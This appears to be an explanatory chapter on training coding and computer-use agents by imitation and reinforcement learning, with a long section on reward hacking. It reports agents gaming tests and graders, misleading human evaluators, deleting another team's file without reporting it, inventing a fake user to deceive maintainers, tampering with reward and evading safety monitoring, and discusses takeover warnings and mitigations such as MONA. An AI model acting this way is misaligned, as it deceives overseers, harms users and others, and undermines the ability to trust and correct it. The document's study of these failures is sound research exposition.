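An outcome reward is a single number for the finished repair. It usually comes from automatic tests, small programs that check whether the software does what it should. Suppose four voucher tests fail before the repair and 200 other tests pass. The reward is 1 if all 204 pass at the end and 0 otherwise. A step reward, which the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) calls a process reward, scores the actions along the way. Opening the faulty file might get a small positive score, and an edit that breaks the checkout might get a negative one.

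### Six minutes or three hours

The cost of a recorded demonstration depends mostly on the length of the task. For *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had people record 22,625 everyday tasks on their own computers, averaging 18.6 steps each. People recorded about ten tasks an hour. The project took six months and cost about $32,000, or $1.41 per task. About $20,000 of the total paid for the recording.

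Much of the remaining money paid for a language model to write an explanation for each step, because the recordings contained only screens and actions. A model trained on about 27,000 recordings without explanations completed 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a similar number of recordings with explanations completed about 20% of the tasks in a revised version of the test, although the researchers had also changed other parts of the training.

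Other large collections also consist of short tasks. *CUA-Suite* (2026) contains about 10,000 expert recordings from 87 professional applications, but they total only 55 hours, or about 20 seconds each. Tasks such as fixing a bug take far longer. In 2025 METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reported 563 attempts by skilled people at the software and research tasks in its HCAST collection, totalling more than 1,500 hours, or about 2.7 hours each. At that rate, 22,625 demonstrations would take one person about 30 years of full-time work.

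A software project's history is only a partial substitute, because it contains the final repair but not the searches, wrong guesses and reasons that led to it. Many developers therefore have a stronger model produce the demonstrations. *OriGent* (2026), which trains agents for hardware engineering, had DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash attempt the tasks and kept 8,447 trajectories that passed the tests. The tests thus served as a reward before any reinforcement learning began, since only trajectories that passed could become demonstrations.

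Successful trajectories still contain mistakes, and these can be useful. *OriGent* kept malformed commands in the record as context for the next action but did not train the model to reproduce them. It did train the model on actions that led to compiler errors, so that the model would learn to diagnose such errors and recover. Wang and colleagues likewise stopped asking people for flawless recordings.

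### States the programmer never visited

A flawless demonstration doesn't show how to recover from a mistake. Suppose the programmer goes straight to the right file, but the learner opens one with a similar name, edits it and breaks the checkout. It then gets an error message that appears in no demonstration, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the standard bound for this problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let T be the number of actions and ε the learner's chance of a mistake in the states that the expert visits. If each action receives a penalty between 0 and 1, the learner's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound grows with T² because the learner has T chances to make a first mistake, which can increase the penalty for up to T actions.

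For example, suppose ε is 0.1% and a learner never recovers from its first mistake. It averages 4.9 wrong actions in a task of 100 actions and 18.8 in a task of 200, almost four times as many. If it recovered immediately from every mistake, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

The paper's remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner first imitates some demonstrations, then attempts the task itself. The expert labels each state the learner reaches with the action they would take. The learner trains on all the labels collected so far, tries again, and gets new labels. In the shop example, the programmer would see the broken checkout and supply the command that undoes the edit.

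With these labels, the bound on the extra cost becomes uTε plus a constant, so it grows linearly with the task length T. Here ε is the error in the states that the learner reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. If a mistake wastes one action and the expert can undo it in two more, u is 3. But if the learner deletes the only copy of the code, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

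The guarantee also requires about uT rounds of labelling and a convex loss, one whose graph is bowl-shaped. A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so the guarantee does not apply to today's agents, though the theory can still guide their training.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. Plain imitation did not improve with more laps by the human expert, because the laps were all alike and never showed how to return from the edge. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In a Super Mario game, the plain imitator often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. With DAgger, the expert labelled those stuck states, and the agent then learned to get free.

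### When the square disappears

Foster and colleagues later showed that plain imitation can avoid the quadratic growth. Their result assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy and that the expert always acts the same way in the same state, which a real programmer may not do.

The learner may be unable to represent the expert. For example, a programmer who has worked on the shop for years acts on knowledge that isn't in the files. Rohatgi and Block (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when this happens, training by next-token prediction can multiply the smallest achievable error by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in experiments. Plain imitation got much worse with length in tasks where the learner could observe only part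 of the situation, and the researchers suspect that the mismatch between learner and expert was more to blame than a shortage of data.

Experts also make slips, which Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*. If the expert enters a random command 5% of the time, only 0.95^100, or 0.6%, of 100-action recordings are free of slips. To match an expert who never slips, a learner that has only recordings may need a number of them that grows exponentially with their length. At a 5% rate, going from 100 to 200 actions multiplies the number needed by about 170. If the expert instead labels the states the learner itself reaches, the number needed grows at most with the square of the length, even though those labels contain slips too. The exponential growth is a worst case, and developers can reduce the problem by discarding recordings that fail the tests.

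Compounding errors are a harder problem for robots. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof that when actions are continuous movements, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, whatever the learning procedure. The growth is milder for the commands a software agent types, which are discrete.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) tried DAgger on software agents in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, with a larger model as the expert. At each turn, they randomly chose whether to carry out the learner's action or the expert's, and they chose the expert's less often as training went on. The label was the expert's action in either case. The table shows the share of real bugs that two small models fixed in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test.

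| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Outcome rewards (GRPO) | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Imitation of the expert's trajectories | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The researchers also measured how far the smaller learner's choices were from the expert's in states the learner had reached. With plain imitation, the distance fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to about 0.13 as training continued, which is the drift the theory predicts. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10.

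This work would be harder for a human expert than giving a demonstration, because the expert would have to understand someone else's half-finished repair at every action. DAgger is therefore most practical when the expert is a model. The poor result for outcome rewards is weak evidence against them, because that run used only 293 tasks, while the other methods used 2,338.

### One number for 100 actions

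Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch between the expert's states and the learner's, because the policy learns from its own attempts. But as with a long answer, a single number scores good and bad steps together. An agent may find the right file and get three of the four failing tests to pass in an attempt that fails overall, or make 40 pointless searches in one that succeeds.

Success also becomes rarer as tasks get longer. If each action has a 3% chance of ruining the repair, only 4.8% of 100-action attempts succeed. GRPO and similar methods make several attempts at the same task and compare each one's reward with the group's average. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Each attempt's difference from the average is then divided by the standard deviation, which gives every action in the successful attempts a weight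 of +1.7 and every action in the others a weight of −0.6. If all eight fail, every weight is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. At a success rate of 4.8%, all eight attempts fail in 68% of groups, and one attempt at a long task can take hours.

Developers can choose tasks of suitable difficulty. When the model succeeds half the time, 99% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures. As the model improves, it needs harder tasks. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) uses the model's failures to decide which tasks to create next. *Cowork-Gym* (2026), which trains agents for office work, leaves out any group in which all attempts got the same reward.

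Partial credit also makes groups more informative. According to the *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), the reward for short programming problems depends on the share of hidden tests that the program passes. In the shop example, an attempt that repairs three of the four voucher tests would then score higher than one that repairs none, even if no attempt in the group repairs all four. However, a patch for the easy cases can outscore one that is nearly right but does not yet pass any tests.

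### Demonstrations first

None of this helps a model that can't yet use its tools, because such a model almost never earns a reward. *Agentic-TTT* (2026), which trains agents to follow an unfamiliar protocol, therefore starts with supervised training on suggested actions that proved useful in a trial, and then switches to rewards.

Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning is common in reports from 2026. *OriGent* and *Cowork-Gym* both use this order, with filtered trajectories for the fine-tuning. In *ExecCritic* (2026), an agent that writes tests first learned from 5,000 examples by a teacher model. It then made eight attempts per bug, and a program ran its tests to determine the reward. *NINJA* (2026) compared the two approaches for agents that search a code base for the source of a bug, and found that reinforcement learning worked better after demonstrations than without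 them.

How much the first stage matters probably depends on how often the model already succeeds. The small models in the experiment by Li and colleagues fixed about one bug in ten, and rewards alone hardly improved them. Another model already fixed 62.7% of the bugs in a different test, and training it with GRPO raised this to 74.5% without a new round of demonstrations. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

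### A reward for opening the right file

Step rewards need a measure of progress during a task. People could judge each action, but they would have to follow the whole repair. Cui and colleagues instead calculate progress automatically, based on whether the agent has found the relevant files and which tests pass.

Each relevant file counts 0.2 once it has appeared in a search result and 1 once the agent has opened it. N is the average over these files. For the tests, let p be the share of the originally failing tests that now pass, and b the share of the originally passing tests that now fail. Then V = p − 0.5b, minus another 0.1 if the agent has broken any test at all. Progress is

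Φ = 0.05N + 0.2V,

and the reward for an action is the change in Φ that it causes. The table applies this to the shop, assuming that the repair involves two files, one for baskets and one for vouchers.

| Action | What happens | Step reward |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | A search result lists the basket file | +0.005 |
| 15 | The agent opens the basket file | +0.020 |
| 22 | The agent opens the voucher file | +0.025 |
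| 31 | The agent opens the basket file again | 0 |
| 40 | An edit repairs two of the four failing tests but breaks 10 of the other 200 | +0.075 |
| 47 | Another edit repairs those 10 | +0.025 |
| 80 | The last two failing tests pass | +0.100 |

These rewards add up to 0.25, the difference between Φ at the end and at the start. An agent can't raise the total by breaking tests and then repairing them, because the repair only restores the reward lost by breaking them. A good edit also depends on the actions before it, so the method passes some of each reward back to those actions. The action just before gets an extra 18% of the reward, and earlier ones get less.

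The outcome still counts most. For each attempt, the researchers subtract the average outcome of the other attempts at the same task from the attempt's own outcome, which gives a number between −1 and 1, and then add the step rewards. When they made the step rewards much larger, results got worse, perhaps because the model explored less.

On SWE-bench Verified, the starting model fixed 53.6% of the bugs. GRPO with outcome rewards raised this to 58.2%, and the method with step rewards raised it to 63.8%. With step rewards, the agent also took fewer actions per task, 82 compared with 114 after GRPO. Removing the rewards for tests lowered the result to 60.7%, and removing those for files lowered it to 62.0%. A competing method that used a model to score the trajectory against a rubric reached 60.5%, and one that rewarded correct formatting and choice of tools did no better than GRPO.

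The method still uses labels. The list of relevant files comes from notes made when the dataset was built or from the files a human programmer changed in the original repair. An agent that finds a good repair somewhere else gets credit for passing the tests but not for its search.

Step rewards can also come from a critic, a second network that learns to predict the final reward from any point in an attempt. An action gets credit if the prediction rises after it. *NINJA* reports that a method with a critic beat one that compared whole attempts, and attributes this to the many decisions in a long search.

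### Back to action 60

If an agent takes 59 good actions, makes a bad edit at action 60, and fails the tests at the end, starting again means repeating the 59 good actions. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves the state of the computer and the conversation after every turn, so the agent can return to any point.

After a failure, the same model reads the attempt and the test results, chooses a point to return to, and writes a new action there. The agent then continues without further help. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a single attempt solved 42.5% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, and at least one of four independent attempts solved 68.1%. Returning to earlier points raised this to 85.8% while generating less than half as much text. Because this method gave the agent feedback from the tests that decide success, the 85.8% doesn't measure what the agent can do alone.

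The result fell to 53.1% when the feedback showed only that an attempt had failed, not which tests it had failed, and to 49.6% when the agent returned to the chosen point without a suggested action. Most of the benefit therefore came from deciding what to do differently based on detailed feedback, which a score of 0 doesn't provide.

Each training group has eight attempts, two from the start and usually six from saved points. The researchers remove the review of the failure from the training text, so the model learns to take the better action unprompted. In effect, the model writes its own demonstrations of how to recover, and the tests select the ones that work. The table shows the share of tasks that Qwen3.8-27B solved.

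| Training | SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7% | 37.2% | 49.4% |
| GRPO | 74.5% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| SPROUT | 84.3% | 40.7% | 64.0% |

Ordinary GRPO made the model worse on two of the three tests, so training with outcome rewards on one set of tasks doesn't reliably improve performance on others. A training step took 2.3 hours with SPROUT instead of 3.8.

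### Who reads 455,362 actions?

One training run by Cui and colleagues included 9,600 attempts and 455,362 actions. At ten seconds per action, a person would take about 1,265 hours to read them all. The final tests took 8.9 seconds per attempt, or about 24 hours of computer time in total.

Nobody reads most of these trajectories during training. People contribute earlier by writing the tests, often for another purpose. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* turns past changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, into tasks with tests that a computer can run. It removes the original repair and the grading tests from the copy of the code that the agent works on, so that the agent can't look up the answer.

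Tasks that don't produce a program to test need other checks. If an agent books a train ticket, for example, a computer can check whether the booking is in the database with the right date and passenger. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* describes such checks of the end state across more than 150 simulated services, and adds a model that judges whether the result is what the user wanted. For bug repairs, it combines tests with a model that examines the patch. *Cowork-Gym* uses code to check that the required files exist and meet fixed rules, and a model to assess their content against a rubric.

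All these checks mainly test the result. If the agent fixed the voucher bug but also copied customer records to a public folder, the 204 tests would still pass and the reward would be 1. A developer who wants to penalise such an action has to anticipate it and write a check for it, or have another model read the trajectory.

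## What happens when the judge is wrong?

The 2017 method that taught a simulated robot to do a backflip was also used to train a simulated hand to grab a ball, with people judging its attempts on video. The hand instead learned to stop between the camera and the ball, where it looked as if it was holding the ball, and people mistakenly rewarded it. OpenAI solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

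Someone demonstrating the grasp could also have made mistakes, but an accurate imitator would have repeated them only as often as they appeared in the recordings. A judge's mistake can have a much larger effect. The fake grasp may have been rare at first, but it earned as much as a real one and was probably easier, so training made it more common. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets a high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure.

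A model trained with rewards can surpass its demonstrators. However, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training language models this way, points out that the model is then limited by how well the reward can identify good outputs. Judges' random mistakes mostly average out, but if a certain kind of output reliably misleads them, the model can learn to produce it every time.

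### A cracked ball

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe this problem mathematically, starting from the premise that evaluators reward what they believe happened. A developer who knew those beliefs could interpret the scores correctly, taking a high score for the fake grasp as evidence that people value real grasps.

In their model, an evaluator cares about certain features of what an agent does. Let f_i be how strongly feature i is really present, b_i how strongly the evaluator believes it is present, and v_i how much the evaluator values it. Then

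true value = Σ f_i v_i, and score = Σ b_i v_i.

For example, suppose the only features that matter are whether the hand grasps the ball and whether it cracks the ball. The evaluator values a grasp at 4 and a crack at −10, but the developer doesn't know these numbers. There are three videos.

| Video | What happened | What the evaluator believes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The hand stops in front of the ball | Grasped, not cracked | 4 |
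| B | The hand grasps the ball and cracks it in full view | Grasped and cracked | −6 |
| C | The hand grasps the ball and cracks it on the far side | Grasped, not cracked | 4 |

Suppose the developer has the scores for videos A and B and knows what the evaluator believed happened in each. The evaluator scored A at 4, believing it showed a grasp, so a grasp is worth 4. They scored B at −6, believing it showed a grasp and a crack, so a crack is worth −10. The hand in A actually neither grasped nor cracked anything, so the developer can correct A's score to 0.

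With only A and C, this is impossible. Both scores show that a grasp is worth 4, but neither gives any information about cracks, because the evaluator never believed there was one. A value of −10 for a crack fits the scores, and so does +10, which would make a cracked ball worth more than an intact one. Lang and Forré give a similar example in which an evaluator misses a security flaw in code, and one set of values that fits the evaluator's scores rewards security flaws.

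Adding video B lets the developer calculate that C is worth −6 instead of 4, even though the evaluator still misses the crack in C. In general, Lang and Forré prove that the scores determine the true value of everything the agent could do if every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations the evaluator believed they saw. Weighted sums of the beliefs about A and B, (1, 0) and (1, 1), can produce any pair of numbers, whereas no multiple of (1, 0) alone equals (1, 1).

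Ordinary reward models learn from the scores without this correction, so they assign a 4 to a hand in front of the ball. Correcting the scores would require knowing what evaluators believe, which is hard because nobody has a full list of the features evaluators care about. Lang and Forré suggest using a large pretrained model to estimate these beliefs. Its internal features wouldn't have to match the evaluator's exactly, as long as a linear formula could translate them into the evaluator's features and beliefs. They report no experiments, and the method can't recover the value of a flaw that no evaluator notices unless something else is known about what evaluators value.

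### A score that keeps rising

A flawed reward can improve a model for a while before it does harm. Suppose 89.9% of a model's answers are ordinary and 10% are good, and the reward model correctly scores the ordinary ones 0.5 and the good ones 0.8. The remaining 0.1% are worthless but score 1 because they exploit a flaw in the reward model.

With the usual drift penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x)e^(r/β), where π₀ is the starting model. The table shows the effect of weakening the penalty.

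| β | Answers that exploit the flaw | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.1% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.9% | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 4.9% | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 35% | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| 0.02 | 99.5% | 1.00 | below 0.01 |

At first, most of the improvement in the score comes from good answers, because they are 100 times as common as the exploits. Later, most of it comes from the exploits. A developer who watches only the score would see steady progress throughout.

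In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges, because asking people at every stage of training would have been too expensive. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's judgements of pairs of answers, then optimised policies against the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the scores given by the smaller models kept rising, while those given by the large model rose and then fell.

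When the researchers sampled n answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest, the stand-in's score followed the formula d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more training comparisons allowed more improvement before the decline.

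The drift penalty gave no measurable improvement in the stand-in's score at a given distance from the starting model, so it had about the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers warned that this result could depend on their settings. To choose when to stop, a developer needs a measure of true quality separate from the reward.

A reward model that copied human judgement perfectly would still copy people's mistakes. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used reward feedback to train models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each output. People approved of the trained models' outputs more often, although these were no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted as right rose by 24 percentage points for the questions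 and 18 for the programs. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and wrong ones more often passed the simple tests people wrote.

Both studies are dated because they used much smaller models than today's. Gao and colleagues measured one model's errors by comparing it with another model. Wen and colleagues measured the errors of people in a hurry, who would probably have caught more mistakes with more time.

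### Cheating rates

For an agent, reward hacking can mean changing the tests that check its work, or reaching the goal in a way the user would not accept. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

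| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of models with similar rates means little. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance.

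These rates don't show why a model cheats. It may have learned in training that cheating is rewarded, or it may have misunderstood the task or failed to notice that a file was in use. A low rate is also ambiguous. In a lecture reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on backflips, said that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for.

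Rates from different tests aren't comparable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks models to find hidden strings of text in simulated computer systems, with rules about which methods they may use. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in AISI's cybersecurity tests tried to cheat, and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. A model that breaks the rules in such a test may appear more capable than it is.

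### For the user or for the grader

To find out why a model behaves as it does, even when it behaves well, researchers have to change something and see what happens. A model whose goal is to do what its developer intended acts identically to one whose goal is the grader's approval, as long as the grader rewards what the developer intended.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the grader's preferences from those of OpenAI's leadership by changing what models believe about them. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers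 used training documents because the model might have recognised a test if the instructions had stated the grader's preference.

They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a reinforcement learning run focused on capabilities, with no safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
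|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the late version's honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader wanted. The trend was similar for trivial preferences, such as which quotation marks to use in code. Across 14 programming tests, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers, although the strength of the trend varied by test. Their behaviour changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

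This is stronger evidence about causes than a cheating rate is. But the trend comes from one training run, and the versions tested are not the o3 that OpenAI released. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by an average of 33 points in the original model and 86 in the cheating version.

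Anthropic studied the effect of flawed rewards more directly in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026). The researchers trained a large model on 80 of the company's real training tasks that they knew were hackable. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. It still behaved well in tests without a clear grader. The researchers picked the tasks for their flaws, so the experiment shows what flawed rewards can do to a model, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

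A 2025 Anthropic study found that models that learned to hack rewards in programming tasks also misbehaved in unrelated ways. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at AISI, follows up on that finding. Human feedback on chats only partly repaired Anthropic's model. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model then seemed well behaved in chats but still misbehaved when programming.

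At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, explains the connection to rewards, which is that training gives models an incentive to get high scores rather than to help people, and models are learning to game the grading.

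Christiano's example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code on GitHub during an AISI test. When the software's maintainers blocked it, the agent invented a second user to persuade them that the code was reasonable. This shows that an agent can deceive people who block its task, but a single case can't show that reward training was the cause. The three-year warning is Christiano's own forecast, and it depends on how quickly AI improves and how developers respond, which none of these studies measures.

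### Closing the loopholes

The most direct fix is to improve the checks, as OpenAI did with its white lines. Developers can also look for loopholes systematically. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in programming tasks so that a computer can reliably detect when an agent uses one, without relying on people or other models to spot the cheating. It also tests whether instructions can prevent cheating, including cheating by methods the instructions don't mention.

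Developers can plant a loophole to test whether an agent is willing to cheat, but this doesn't uncover the loopholes they left by accident. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a kind of biased reasoning behind several security incidents had decreased in its newer models, and suggested that better training tasks were the reason. It also reported that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. In the interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view that fixing loopholes and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

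Better checks don't necessarily change what a model is trying to do. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts what the grader will score highly gets the full reward, so training puts no pressure on it to change. Punishing the cheating a developer detects may only teach the model which kinds of cheating get detected.

Developers can also reward steps that a person can follow, instead of the final result. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a version of this called MONA. An overseer scores each action by how sensible it looks as part of a plan, and the action gets no credit for what happens later. For example, the agent repairing the online shop might weaken a test at action 20 so that a bad repair passes at action 80. Rewarding the outcome would reinforce both actions, but under MONA, action 20 earns a reward only if the overseer approves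 of weakening the test.

In small test environments, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned hacks that took several steps, while agents trained with MONA did not. But a MONA agent also can't learn a good plan if the overseer doesn't see the point of its early steps. MONA doesn't protect against a single action that fools the overseer, such as stopping in front of the ball.

### Is imitation safer?

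A more drastic response is to train only on demonstrations, without rewards. Imitation doesn't search for outputs that a judge scores highly. In the example with the three kinds of answer, a model that accurately imitated the original mix would exploit the flaw in 0.1% of its answers, however long it trained. Reinforcement learning with a weak drift penalty raised this to 99.5%.

This advantage depends on the demonstrations. If the programmers who write them all forget the same security check, the imitator will forget it too. Correct demonstrations can also cause errors, as when a model learns to state facts it has no information about. Poor demonstrations can also affect a model's answers to unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave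 harmful or hostile answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time. The training was purely supervised, so there was no reward to exploit.

The effect depends on what the examples imply about the assistant. When users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security, the model did not become hostile. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a remedy based on the same idea, called inoculation prompting. Researchers trained a model on demonstrations of cheating on tests, with instructions that asked for the cheating, and the model didn't learn to cheat when nobody asked. Anthropic also tried this remedy in reward training.

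Models can even copy a bad example without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' earlier work. When the record was empty and the agents knew only that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A single bad example can therefore spread through a group of agents, although Vaid measured the effect of examples in the agents' instructions and shared records, not in training data.

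Some demonstrations are a model's own attempts that passed the tests, so the judge's errors end up in the training data. Suppose a model cheats its way past the tests in 0.1% of attempts. If it solves the task legitimately in half of its attempts, only about 0.2% of the demonstrations will be cheats. If the task is so hard that it succeeds legitimately in just 0.1% of attempts, half of the demonstrations will be cheats.

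Developers can inspect demonstrations before training on them, whereas the outputs that exploit a reward may not exist until training is under way. But inspection also depends on a reviewer's judgement, and a reviewer who would miss a hidden second password in 600 lines of code written by an AI system would also miss it in a demonstration.
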